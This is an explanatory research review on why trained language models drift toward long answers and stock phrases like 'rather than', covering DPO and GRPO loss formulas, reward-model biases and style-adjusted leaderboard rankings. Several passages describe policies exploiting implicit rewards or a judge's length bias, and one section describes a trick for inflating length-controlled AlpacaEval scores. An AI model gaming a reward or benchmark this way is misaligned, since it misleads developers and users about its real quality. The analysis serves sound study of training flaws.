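Neglecting an attribute can cause a net loss, and the second theorem gives conditions under which it must. Roughly, each further increase in the rewarded attributes has to become less valuable compared with what it displaces, and at least one omitted attribute has to be able to fall far enough to do serious harm.

Long answers seem to meet the first condition. The third example of how to use a Python function is usually less helpful than the first, but takes about as long to read. If the reward rises a little with every addition and doesn't include a penalty for the reader's time, training favours longer answers until something else limits them, such as the length limits in OpenAI's summarisation work and Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment.

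The theorem describes unrestricted optimisation, though, and a KL penalty or an early stop can end training long before the reader's time is exhausted. Raters don't ignore time completely either, since some mark down obvious padding. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep improving the outcome if they revise the proxy often enough, each time including the attributes that matter most at that point. This result requires that the machine change the world slowly and not waste resources. Once a chatbot's answers have become long, the reader's time would be one of the attributes to include.

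## Can answers grow longer without anyone preferring length?

Training can make answers longer even if neither the raters nor the reward model favours length. In that case, the cause is how the loss combines an answer's tokens into a single number. Better raters or more varied labels would not stop this growth, but changing one term in the training code might.

### Adding up tokens in DPO

In DPO the policy serves as its own reward model. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward, which is a logarithm, is a sum:

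implicit reward = β × Σ log(policy probability of token / reference probability of token)

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.05. The answer's reward is 0.5 if it has 100 tokens and 1.5 if it has 300, although the change per token is the same.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO learns too much from long preferred answers and too little from short ones. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, because the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one.

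Neither argument is conclusive. DPO's derivation requires the probability of the whole answer, so the sum is not a mistake. In Lu and colleagues' formula for the gradient, a pair that already has a large margin gets less weight, which works against the effect they describe. The difference in sensitivity that Liu, Bai and colleagues found disappears when measured in log-probabilities.

Lu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model, with standard DPO and with a version that compares equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from the two answers. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks.

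| Training pairs | Standard DPO | Equal numbers of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Preferred answer shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

The labels in each row are the same, so the nine-point difference in the middle row comes from the formula. But the model scored 49.69 before this training, so on those pairs the new formula only prevented damage.

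The effect on length varied. With the full dataset, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 262 tokens to 372 under standard DPO and to 339 under the new version, about 30% less growth. Under the new version, a smaller model wrote 113 tokens instead of 250 on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, but 70 instead of 54 on Reddit summaries. Standard DPO left the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct almost unchanged, at 422 tokens compared with 421. But when Liu, Bai and colleagues used the same model and preference data, its answers grew from 326 tokens to 393. The sum evidently doesn't lengthen answers by a fixed amount, and other training settings matter a good deal.

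### A length penalty for DPO

A few months earlier, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) published the first study of length in DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small model even then. Preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the Helpful and Harmless data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

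Park and colleagues then tested how well length predicted the implicit reward. Length explained little or none of the variance in reward on answers from the dataset, but 30% to 46% on the policy's own answers. They concluded that the policy was exploiting the implicit reward on answers unlike any in the training data, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart.

But some of that correlation arises because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. On average, a policy gives the tokens it generates a higher log-probability than the reference model does, which is why the KL divergence is never negative. A longer answer has more of these terms, which are positive on average, so its implicit reward tends to be higher even if the policy has learned no preference for length. Answers from the dataset need not show this pattern, because the policy didn't generate them.

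Their remedy was to subtract α points from the reward for every token. The usual derivation then gives the loss

−log sigmoid(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

where an answer's log-ratio is log(policy probability / reference probability). With α = 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5. The pair's weight in the first update falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and if the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy thus learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

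GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, adding the penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Some models with the penalty and a small β wrote answers about as short as those from ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5. Their win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and 15% on the summaries.

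In one ordinary DPO run, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of the first pass through the data, when the win rate also peaked. With the length penalty, the win rate kept improving for two passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features.

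Later tests of the penalty gave mixed results. Liu, Bai and colleagues tried it on six models, and it shortened AlpacaEval 2 answers for all of them. The length-adjusted win rate rose for four models and fell for two. In Lu and colleagues' test on Tulu 2, answers became shorter than before DPO (250 tokens), and the adjusted win rate was 13.4%, compared with 15.0% for ordinary DPO. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also reports that in 11 of Park and colleagues' 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

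Some developers now divide the sum by the answer's length. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a new model trained this way. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss for the open model OLMo 2, though its standard DPO runs still use the sum. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), 447 of the 647 preference pairs taught a wordy analytical style, and the researchers divided by length because otherwise the policy could have met the training objective on those pairs through length alone.

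But division can make results worse. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding it to a variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Division also doesn't remove any preference for length the policy has learned from the labels.

### Dividing by length in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models largely on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A program awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no rater or reward model can introduce a preference for length. Yet DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from early 2025, gave steadily longer responses during such training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

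Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth to the training formula, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The original GRPO loss then averages over the tokens in each response, so every token has the weight

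advantage / number of tokens in the response

If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the penalty per token is 0.01 for the short response and only 0.001 for the long one. Training therefore discourages the long response less. Among correct responses, training encourages short ones more.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response, advantage +1 | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |
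| Wrong response, advantage −1 | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |

The formula should therefore make correct responses shorter and wrong ones longer. As *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out, training only on correct responses should then shorten the output, and training only on wrong ones should lengthen it. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method with a similar bias produced longer outputs when it used both kinds of response than when it used only correct ones.

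Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected loss, Dr. GRPO, that divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum permitted length. If that constant is 1,000 tokens, every token in both wrong responses gets a penalty of 0.001. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on mathematics problems with each of the two losses, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer with both while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing with GRPO but not with Dr. GRPO. Wrong responses on the test benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and reasoning performance held up. Because the early growth occurred with both losses, it must have had a cause other than the difference between them.

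The same flaw appeared in all five open-source versions of PPO that they checked. The code divided by response length, although the published PPO formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every text block has the same length.

Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as fairly minor in GRPO because correct and wrong responses roughly balance. In GSPO, a related method in which correct responses dominate the updates, the bias makes responses shorter.

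Another correction divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses, and the developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted a version of it to avoid a length bias. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this correction has its own bias. If wrong responses average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong ones have twice as much influence. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a method with this correction consistently produced longer responses than GRPO. Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier, though, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

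### Longer reasoning and longer answers

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and the user may never read that reasoning. Extra reasoning uses more computing time and makes the user wait, but it can turn a wrong answer into a right one. A longer final answer takes longer to read, whether or not it is better.

More reasoning helps only up to a point. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the best length-penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per response. Without a penalty, the model used over 12,000 tokens per response and got 19.5% right, even though its loss averaged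 over all the tokens in a group.

When Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, the most common answer was correct more often as length increased, but individual responses differed from it more often. A developer who takes a majority vote could therefore still benefit from reasoning that is longer than is best for a single response.

Other models show different patterns. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44.4% of the time in the longest. Qwen3's accuracy was about the same at every length. Harder problems tend to take longer, so DeepSeek-R1's drop doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the mistakes.

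*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lengthened responses even to problems that the model already solved every time. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, became more common on both hard and easy problems. The researchers think that the model learns a habit on hard problems and carries it over to easy ones. That would lengthen answers without a preference for length or a flaw in the loss.

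Training can also shorten answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank responses almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing out its reasoning. With a richer reward and no length penalty, responses grew out of control.

There is less evidence on final answers, partly because researchers often count reasoning and answer tokens together. Li and colleagues, for example, report that Qwen3-8B's responses doubled in length, but they don't separate the reasoning from the answer.

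### Telling the causes apart

Li and colleagues blame the doubling on length bias in the reward, but they used standard GRPO, whose formula could also have contributed. Their length-adjusted reward kept responses near their original length. This doesn't identify the cause, because a strong enough penalty can offset growth from any source.

| Test | If the formula is the cause | If the reward favours length |
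|---|---|---|
| Change how the loss counts tokens, but keep the labels or rewards | Growth slows or stops | Growth continues |
| With GRPO, track good and bad responses separately | Bad responses grow more than good ones | Both grow |
| Before training the policy, score equally good answers of different lengths | Scores don't depend on length | Longer answers score higher |

The last test needs a separate reward model, because DPO's implicit reward contains the sum over tokens and so can rise with length for either reason.

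Both causes can operate in the same project. Olmo 3's developers changed the loss for reinforcement learning. They also edited the preference data for their non-reasoning model to encourage shorter answers, because they had found that the usual ways of collecting such data often promote wordiness.

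## Do phrases such as "X rather than Y" spread for the same reason?

Such phrases probably spread partly for the same reason, but the evidence is weaker than it is for length. "Rather than" states a claim by rejecting an alternative, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Recent AI models use this ordinary English phrase far more often than people used to. Human raters slightly favour answers that contain it, much as they favour lists and bold text. But the most direct test, which compared successive training stages of an open model, found that use of the phrase did not increase after preference training.

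### How common the phrase has become

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted the phrase in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produces language models. It compared 4,744 papers from 2019, before AI writing tools were common, with 1,821 from 2026. The phrase's rate rose from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%, and the average 2026 paper had eight uses.

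Some similar phrases became less common. "Instead of", for example, fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words. But "X, not Y" rose about tenfold after a correction for false matches, even more steeply than "rather than" did.

The researchers also gave AI models the titles and abstracts of 400 real papers and had the models write the rest. The table gives uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words.

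| Writer | 200 papers from 2019 | 200 papers from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, had also been through preference training, yet it used the phrase no more often than the 2019 authors did. In a smaller test, three recent Claude models used it far more often than the 2019 authors and about as often as the 2026 authors. One would expect this if many of the 2026 authors had written with the help of such a model, but the comparison can't prove that they did.

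### What annoys readers

Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which paper each came from. Among the 652 uses sampled from 2026 papers, one annotator found 11.5% annoying and the other 8.3%. Among the 248 from 2019, the first annotator found four annoying and the second found none.

They seldom objected to the same sentences. Of the 2026 uses, 116 annoyed at least one of them and only 13 annoyed both. Even so, a paper with many uses is likely to contain one that annoys any given reader. If each use has a chance p of annoying someone, the chance that a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use is

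1 − (1 − p)^k

For a paper with eight uses, this gives 62% with the first annotator's labels. Many papers have fewer uses, and the estimate across all the 2026 papers is 51% for the first annotator and 42% for the second. For 2019 papers, the estimates are about 1% and zero, respectively. The formula assumes that authors who use the phrase often are no more careful with it than others, and the labels support this. In papers with at least 35 uses, the share of annoying uses was at least as high as in other papers.

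Both annotators expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. Hiding the source helped, but they could still partly guess it, because both thought passages from 2026 papers sounded AI-written far more often than passages from 2019 papers. Guessing the source probably doesn't explain the whole difference in annoyance, since one annotator's annoyance was unrelated to how AI-written a paper seemed and the other's was only weakly related.

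The annoying uses tended to praise the chosen option and disparage the rejected one. Many were also disavowals, in which authors decline to make a stronger claim about their own work. In a separate set that mixed real and AI-written papers, the first annotator disliked 52% of disavowals and 9% of other uses, and the second disliked 21% and 5%. The 2019 papers in that set contained no disavowals, while 28% of GPT-5.6-sol's uses were disavowals.

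### Do raters and reward models favour it?

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for the phrase in four sets of preference pairs. The table gives odds ratios, adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 means an answer containing the phrase was more likely to be preferred.

| Dataset | Judge | Pairs | "Rather than" | "Not only … but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | People | 7,000 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 22,000 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
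| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 270,000 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61,000 | 0.99 | 1.39 |

An odds ratio of 1.37 raises an even chance of winning to about 58%, and 1.24 raises it to 55%. This preference is about as strong as the one for longer answers in the WebGPT data, which was enough for training to more than double answer length. It could therefore be enough to make a model use the phrase habitually. But answers that contain "rather than" may also be better argued, and the analysis adjusted only for length. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback show no preference for the phrase.

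To isolate the phrase's effect, the researchers took 424 sentences from the papers and made two altered versions of each. One left out the "rather than" clause, and the other replaced it with a clause of the same length that drew no contrast. Four reward models from the Skywork family scored all three versions. The table shows how many points each clause added compared with the version that had neither.

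| Reward model | "Rather than" clause | Replacement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.88 | +0.62 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.83 | +0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | +1.54 | +0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.46 | +1.33 |

More than half of the gain came from adding text of any kind. The original clause still beat the replacement in 67% to 71% of sentences, depending on the reward model. This preference may reflect the content of the original clause, since each sentence had only one replacement. Three of the four reward models gave the clause a larger bonus in sentences that had annoyed the first annotator than in sentences the annotator found legitimate.

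*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference for a Mandarin construction meaning "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. The researchers classified 307 of the models' uses by whether the context gave any reason to consider X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. They judged 53% of these uses correct but unnecessary, compared with a third of a small human sample.

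They then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare each answer with a version that stated only Y. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the version with the contrast averaged 0.632 when the contrast was needed and 0.630 when nothing in the context had raised X. A second judge, GPT-6.1-sol, had a much weaker preference for the contrast, but it was no stronger where the contrast was needed. If a reward gives the same credit in both cases, it doesn't train a policy to recognize when the contrast is useful.

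### Problems with this explanation

If preference training causes the habit, the phrase should become more common after that training. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this by having three versions of Tülu 3 8B write papers from the same titles and abstracts. The model's developers had published it at each stage of training.

| Stage | Rate, 2019 titles | Rate, 2026 titles |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
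| After DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The rates did not rise consistently, but this is a weak test because the papers were short and no version used the phrase in more than 13 of the 46 papers based on 2026 titles. The labels that Tülu 3 learned from also favoured the phrase only slightly, with an odds ratio of 1.09.

Peng and colleagues found the opposite result on the same model for the Mandarin construction, which became more common after DPO in both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but the labels don't seem to explain the increase. After adjustment for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, both compatible with no preference. The construction was also very rare in the data, appearing in 86 preferred and 75 rejected answers among Tülu 3's 272,000 pairs.

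Supervised fine-tuning may contribute too. In all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined, the Mandarin construction was more common after supervised fine-tuning than before it, though for OLMo 2 this was true only when cut-off answers were counted. In English, Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate. The stylistic differences were largest in models trained to follow instructions, but that training usually includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

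Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect a more specific cause. Developers train models to be honest and to avoid overclaiming, and an easy way to look careful is to mention a stronger claim and decline to make it. UltraFeedback allows a partial test, because its creators assigned each answer a randomly chosen instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only … but", which strengthens a claim, by 32%. Telling models to state their confidence did not make "rather than" more common. The models dated from 2023 and were responding to a prompt, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers reward honesty in training.

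They also mention an essay in which Eryk Salvaggio attributes "it's not X, it's Y" to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Tülu 3's last stage used that kind of training and didn't make "rather than" more common, but that result is as uncertain as the one for DPO.

Both studies found heavy use mainly in commercial models, whose training data are private, so outsiders can't tell which labels or rewards were responsible. But OpenAI could investigate when its own models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as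 the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to responses without the personality. In this case a faulty reward clearly created a verbal habit, although it rewarded one particular style and did not come from raters' general preferences.

### A cost that builds up across answers

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, but the repetition was a problem. Zamaraeva and colleagues make a similar argument about "rather than". A rater who sees one answer explicitly reject an alternative may take it as a sign of care, and the phrasing becomes tiresome only when it recurs throughout a paper and a whole literature.

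A preference pair can't record the problem of a phrase being repeated across many answers. The reward model scores each answer from its prompt and text alone, so it can't penalize a phrase for having appeared in fifty earlier answers the reader saw. A careful rater could at least notice excessive length, because it is visible in a single answer.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a phrase makes any single answer 0.1 points better, but that each previous encounter with it takes away 0.005 points. If someone reads n answers containing the phrase, the total benefit is

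0.1 × n − 0.005 × n(n − 1)/2

After 20 such answers, the reader is 1.05 points better off. After 41, the benefit is gone, and after 100, the reader is 14.75 points worse off. A rater who judges each answer on its own would correctly prefer the version with the phrase every time, so a policy trained on those labels would learn to use it in all 100.

Raters who read hundreds of answers from the same model may get tired of a phrase and start marking down answers that use it, so the labels could partly reflect the annoyance of repetition. But the reward model would learn to deduct the same amount whether a reader is seeing the phrase for the first time or the fiftieth.

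There is little direct evidence that irritation grows in this way. Zamaraeva and colleagues' first annotator felt increasingly annoyed while labelling, but marked about the same share of uses as annoying from beginning to end. The estimate that about half of 2026 papers contain an annoying use doesn't require growing irritation either, because it assumes each use has a fixed chance of being annoying. A rater could notice that kind of irritation in a single answer. The labels might still not reflect it, because they come from general chatbot tasks, where a disavowal may be more welcome than in a scientific paper.

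Measuring repetition requires many answers from the same model. *SlopBench* (2026) collects up to ten answers from each of 18 models to each of 112 writing tasks. One of its scores compares an answer's opening with the openings of the same model's other answers to that task. Developers could use a score like this in training, though the benchmark's rankings change with the type of writing and the weight given to each measure.

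### Other verbal habits

*AI Tells* (Druck, Paredes and Smith, 2026) compares 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine AI models wrote on the same topics. It counts a word or phrase as a "tell" if a model used it at least twice as often as people did, and finds nearly 13,000 of them. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often.

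About 65% of the tells were each found in only one company's models. If the habits came only from tastes common to most raters, the companies' models should share more of them. Differences in the companies' training data and rewards must matter too.

The habits also change quickly. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did, but it had slightly more tells than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of them. Graphite's update to *AI Tells* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5 but had only 4% fewer tells, at 2,548. Developers may be removing the habits that people complain about while others take their place. Franzen (2026) notes in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that each model received a single fixed prompt with no instruction to avoid such habits. Users who ask for a particular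 style may therefore see fewer of them.

### Are people starting to write this way?

Phrases that AI favours have become more common online, but that doesn't show that people have changed how they write. Pew Research Center studied 490,000 web pages and found that "negative parallelism", which includes phrases such as "it's not X, it's Y", rose from 0.87 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026. AI began to write much of the web over roughly the same period. Its share of new articles, blog posts and listicles has stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

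If AI wrote half of the text in Pew's sample and people still used the phrases at the 2023 rate, AI would need to use them about 4.4 times as often as people to account for the entire rise. Druck and colleagues found a much higher ratio, 12, for corrective phrases in GPT-6 Astra, although the two studies count somewhat different phrases.

The same problem affects the NLP papers, since nobody knows how much of each one an AI model wrote. When authors posted revised versions, the average rate of "rather than" rose slightly, from 0.92 to 0.99 per 1,000 words, with about as many papers going down as up. But the authors may have used AI for the revisions too. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their own paper with Claude, then deleted ten instances of "rather than" that it had introduced. Transcripts of unscripted speech or essays from supervised exams would be better evidence of whether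 people have picked up the habit themselves.

Readers' suspicions may discourage people from copying such phrases. Zamaraeva and colleagues asked two further readers to judge whether short passages were AI-written. Neither could reliably tell GPT's papers from those of 2019, but both were more suspicious of passages that contained "rather than" or a similar contrast. More practiced readers can do much better with longer texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong for only one of 300 articles. These users relied heavily on particular words as clues.

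## Have length and formatting distorted the rankings of models?

Length and formatting have distorted the rankings to some extent. When Chatbot Arena adjusted its rankings for both in August 2024, the top model stayed first, but another fell from 6th place to 18th. A similar adjustment on a rival leaderboard in 2025 changed which model came first. Neither result proves that voters chose badly, since the longer answers may also have been better.

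### How votes become scores

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It then uses the Bradley-Terry formula to score each model rather than each answer.

A logistic regression finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so the site can rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. On the usual Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model that beats another 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

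A high rank is worth a lot to a developer. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. If voters favour long answers, developers have an incentive to make their models' answers longer, just as a reward model that favours length pushes a model towards longer answers during training.

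Developers can also select models directly for a high score. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets a company test several unreleased variants of a model anonymously and see the results privately. Releasing the variant with the highest score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised undisclosed private tests and selective reporting of scores. It also found that companies with proprietary models got more of the site's data than open-model developers, which made it easier for them to overfit to the leaderboard.

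Some of the advantage from testing many variants is luck. If ten variants are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, the site has marked its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes remove the luck, but a variant that won because it wrote longer answers will probably keep winning.

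### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The clearest demonstration that length could change a ranking comes from an older benchmark, the 2024 version of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and judged other models' answers against them. The same judge strongly favoured bold text and lists in counterfactual pairs. A model's win rate was the average probability, over 805 prompts, that the judge preferred its answer to the baseline.

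In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had models answer in three ways: normally, as concisely as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and with as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates in percent for four of the models, before and after adjusting for length.

| Model | Brief, before → after | Normal, before → after | Wordy, before → after |
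|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% under normal conditions because it is competing with itself, but one sentence of instructions could move its score anywhere from 22.9% to 64.3%. Claude 2.1 was level with the older GPT-4 when both answered normally, but well ahead when only Claude was told to be wordy.

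To make the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

The model term represents the model's strength relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge rewards extra length from that model. The tanh function levels off, so going from 1,000 extra words to 1,100 matters less than going from none to 100. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

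The adjustment removed most of what GPT-4 Turbo gained from wordiness, but much less of what Claude 2.1 gained. After the adjustment, a wordy Claude 2.1 was still level with the older GPT-4 answering normally.

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Three open models that had been trained on preferences and gave longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias, though it doesn't show whether they did so deliberately.

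The adjusted ranking also agreed better with people's votes. Across 38 models, its Spearman correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had overvalued length compared with human voters. It can't show whether the voters overvalued length too, because Chatbot Arena did not yet adjust for it.

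The adjustment created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the model's many losses to short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the adjusted rate was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

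### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, controlled for four features: the number of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature, it calculated the difference between the two answers as a share of their total:

difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

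Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that it could compare the features' effects, and added them to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + Σ (coefficient × difference in feature)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival. Its log-odds are log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If its answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure and the coefficient for length is 0.25, the controlled log-odds are

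0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155

This corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, and the model's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 27. If the model had won 80% of the votes, the same adjustment would have lowered its win rate only to about 76%. Style control therefore most affects the ranking of models with similar scores.

The coefficients that LMSYS estimated from real votes were as follows.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
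|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features in the regression, a one-unit lead in length raises an even chance of winning to about 56%, and a one-unit lead in lists raises it to just under 51%. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the larger coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The same correlation may explain much of the advantage lists had in the simple counts of preferred and rejected Chatbot Arena answers.

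Controlling for all four features changed the ranks of some well-known models of the time considerably.

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
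| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Five of these models had shared sixth place, and the two small, cheap ones fell furthest. LMSYS began its article by asking why GPT-4o mini did so well and Claude so badly when users' own experience suggested otherwise, and style seems to be a large part of the answer.

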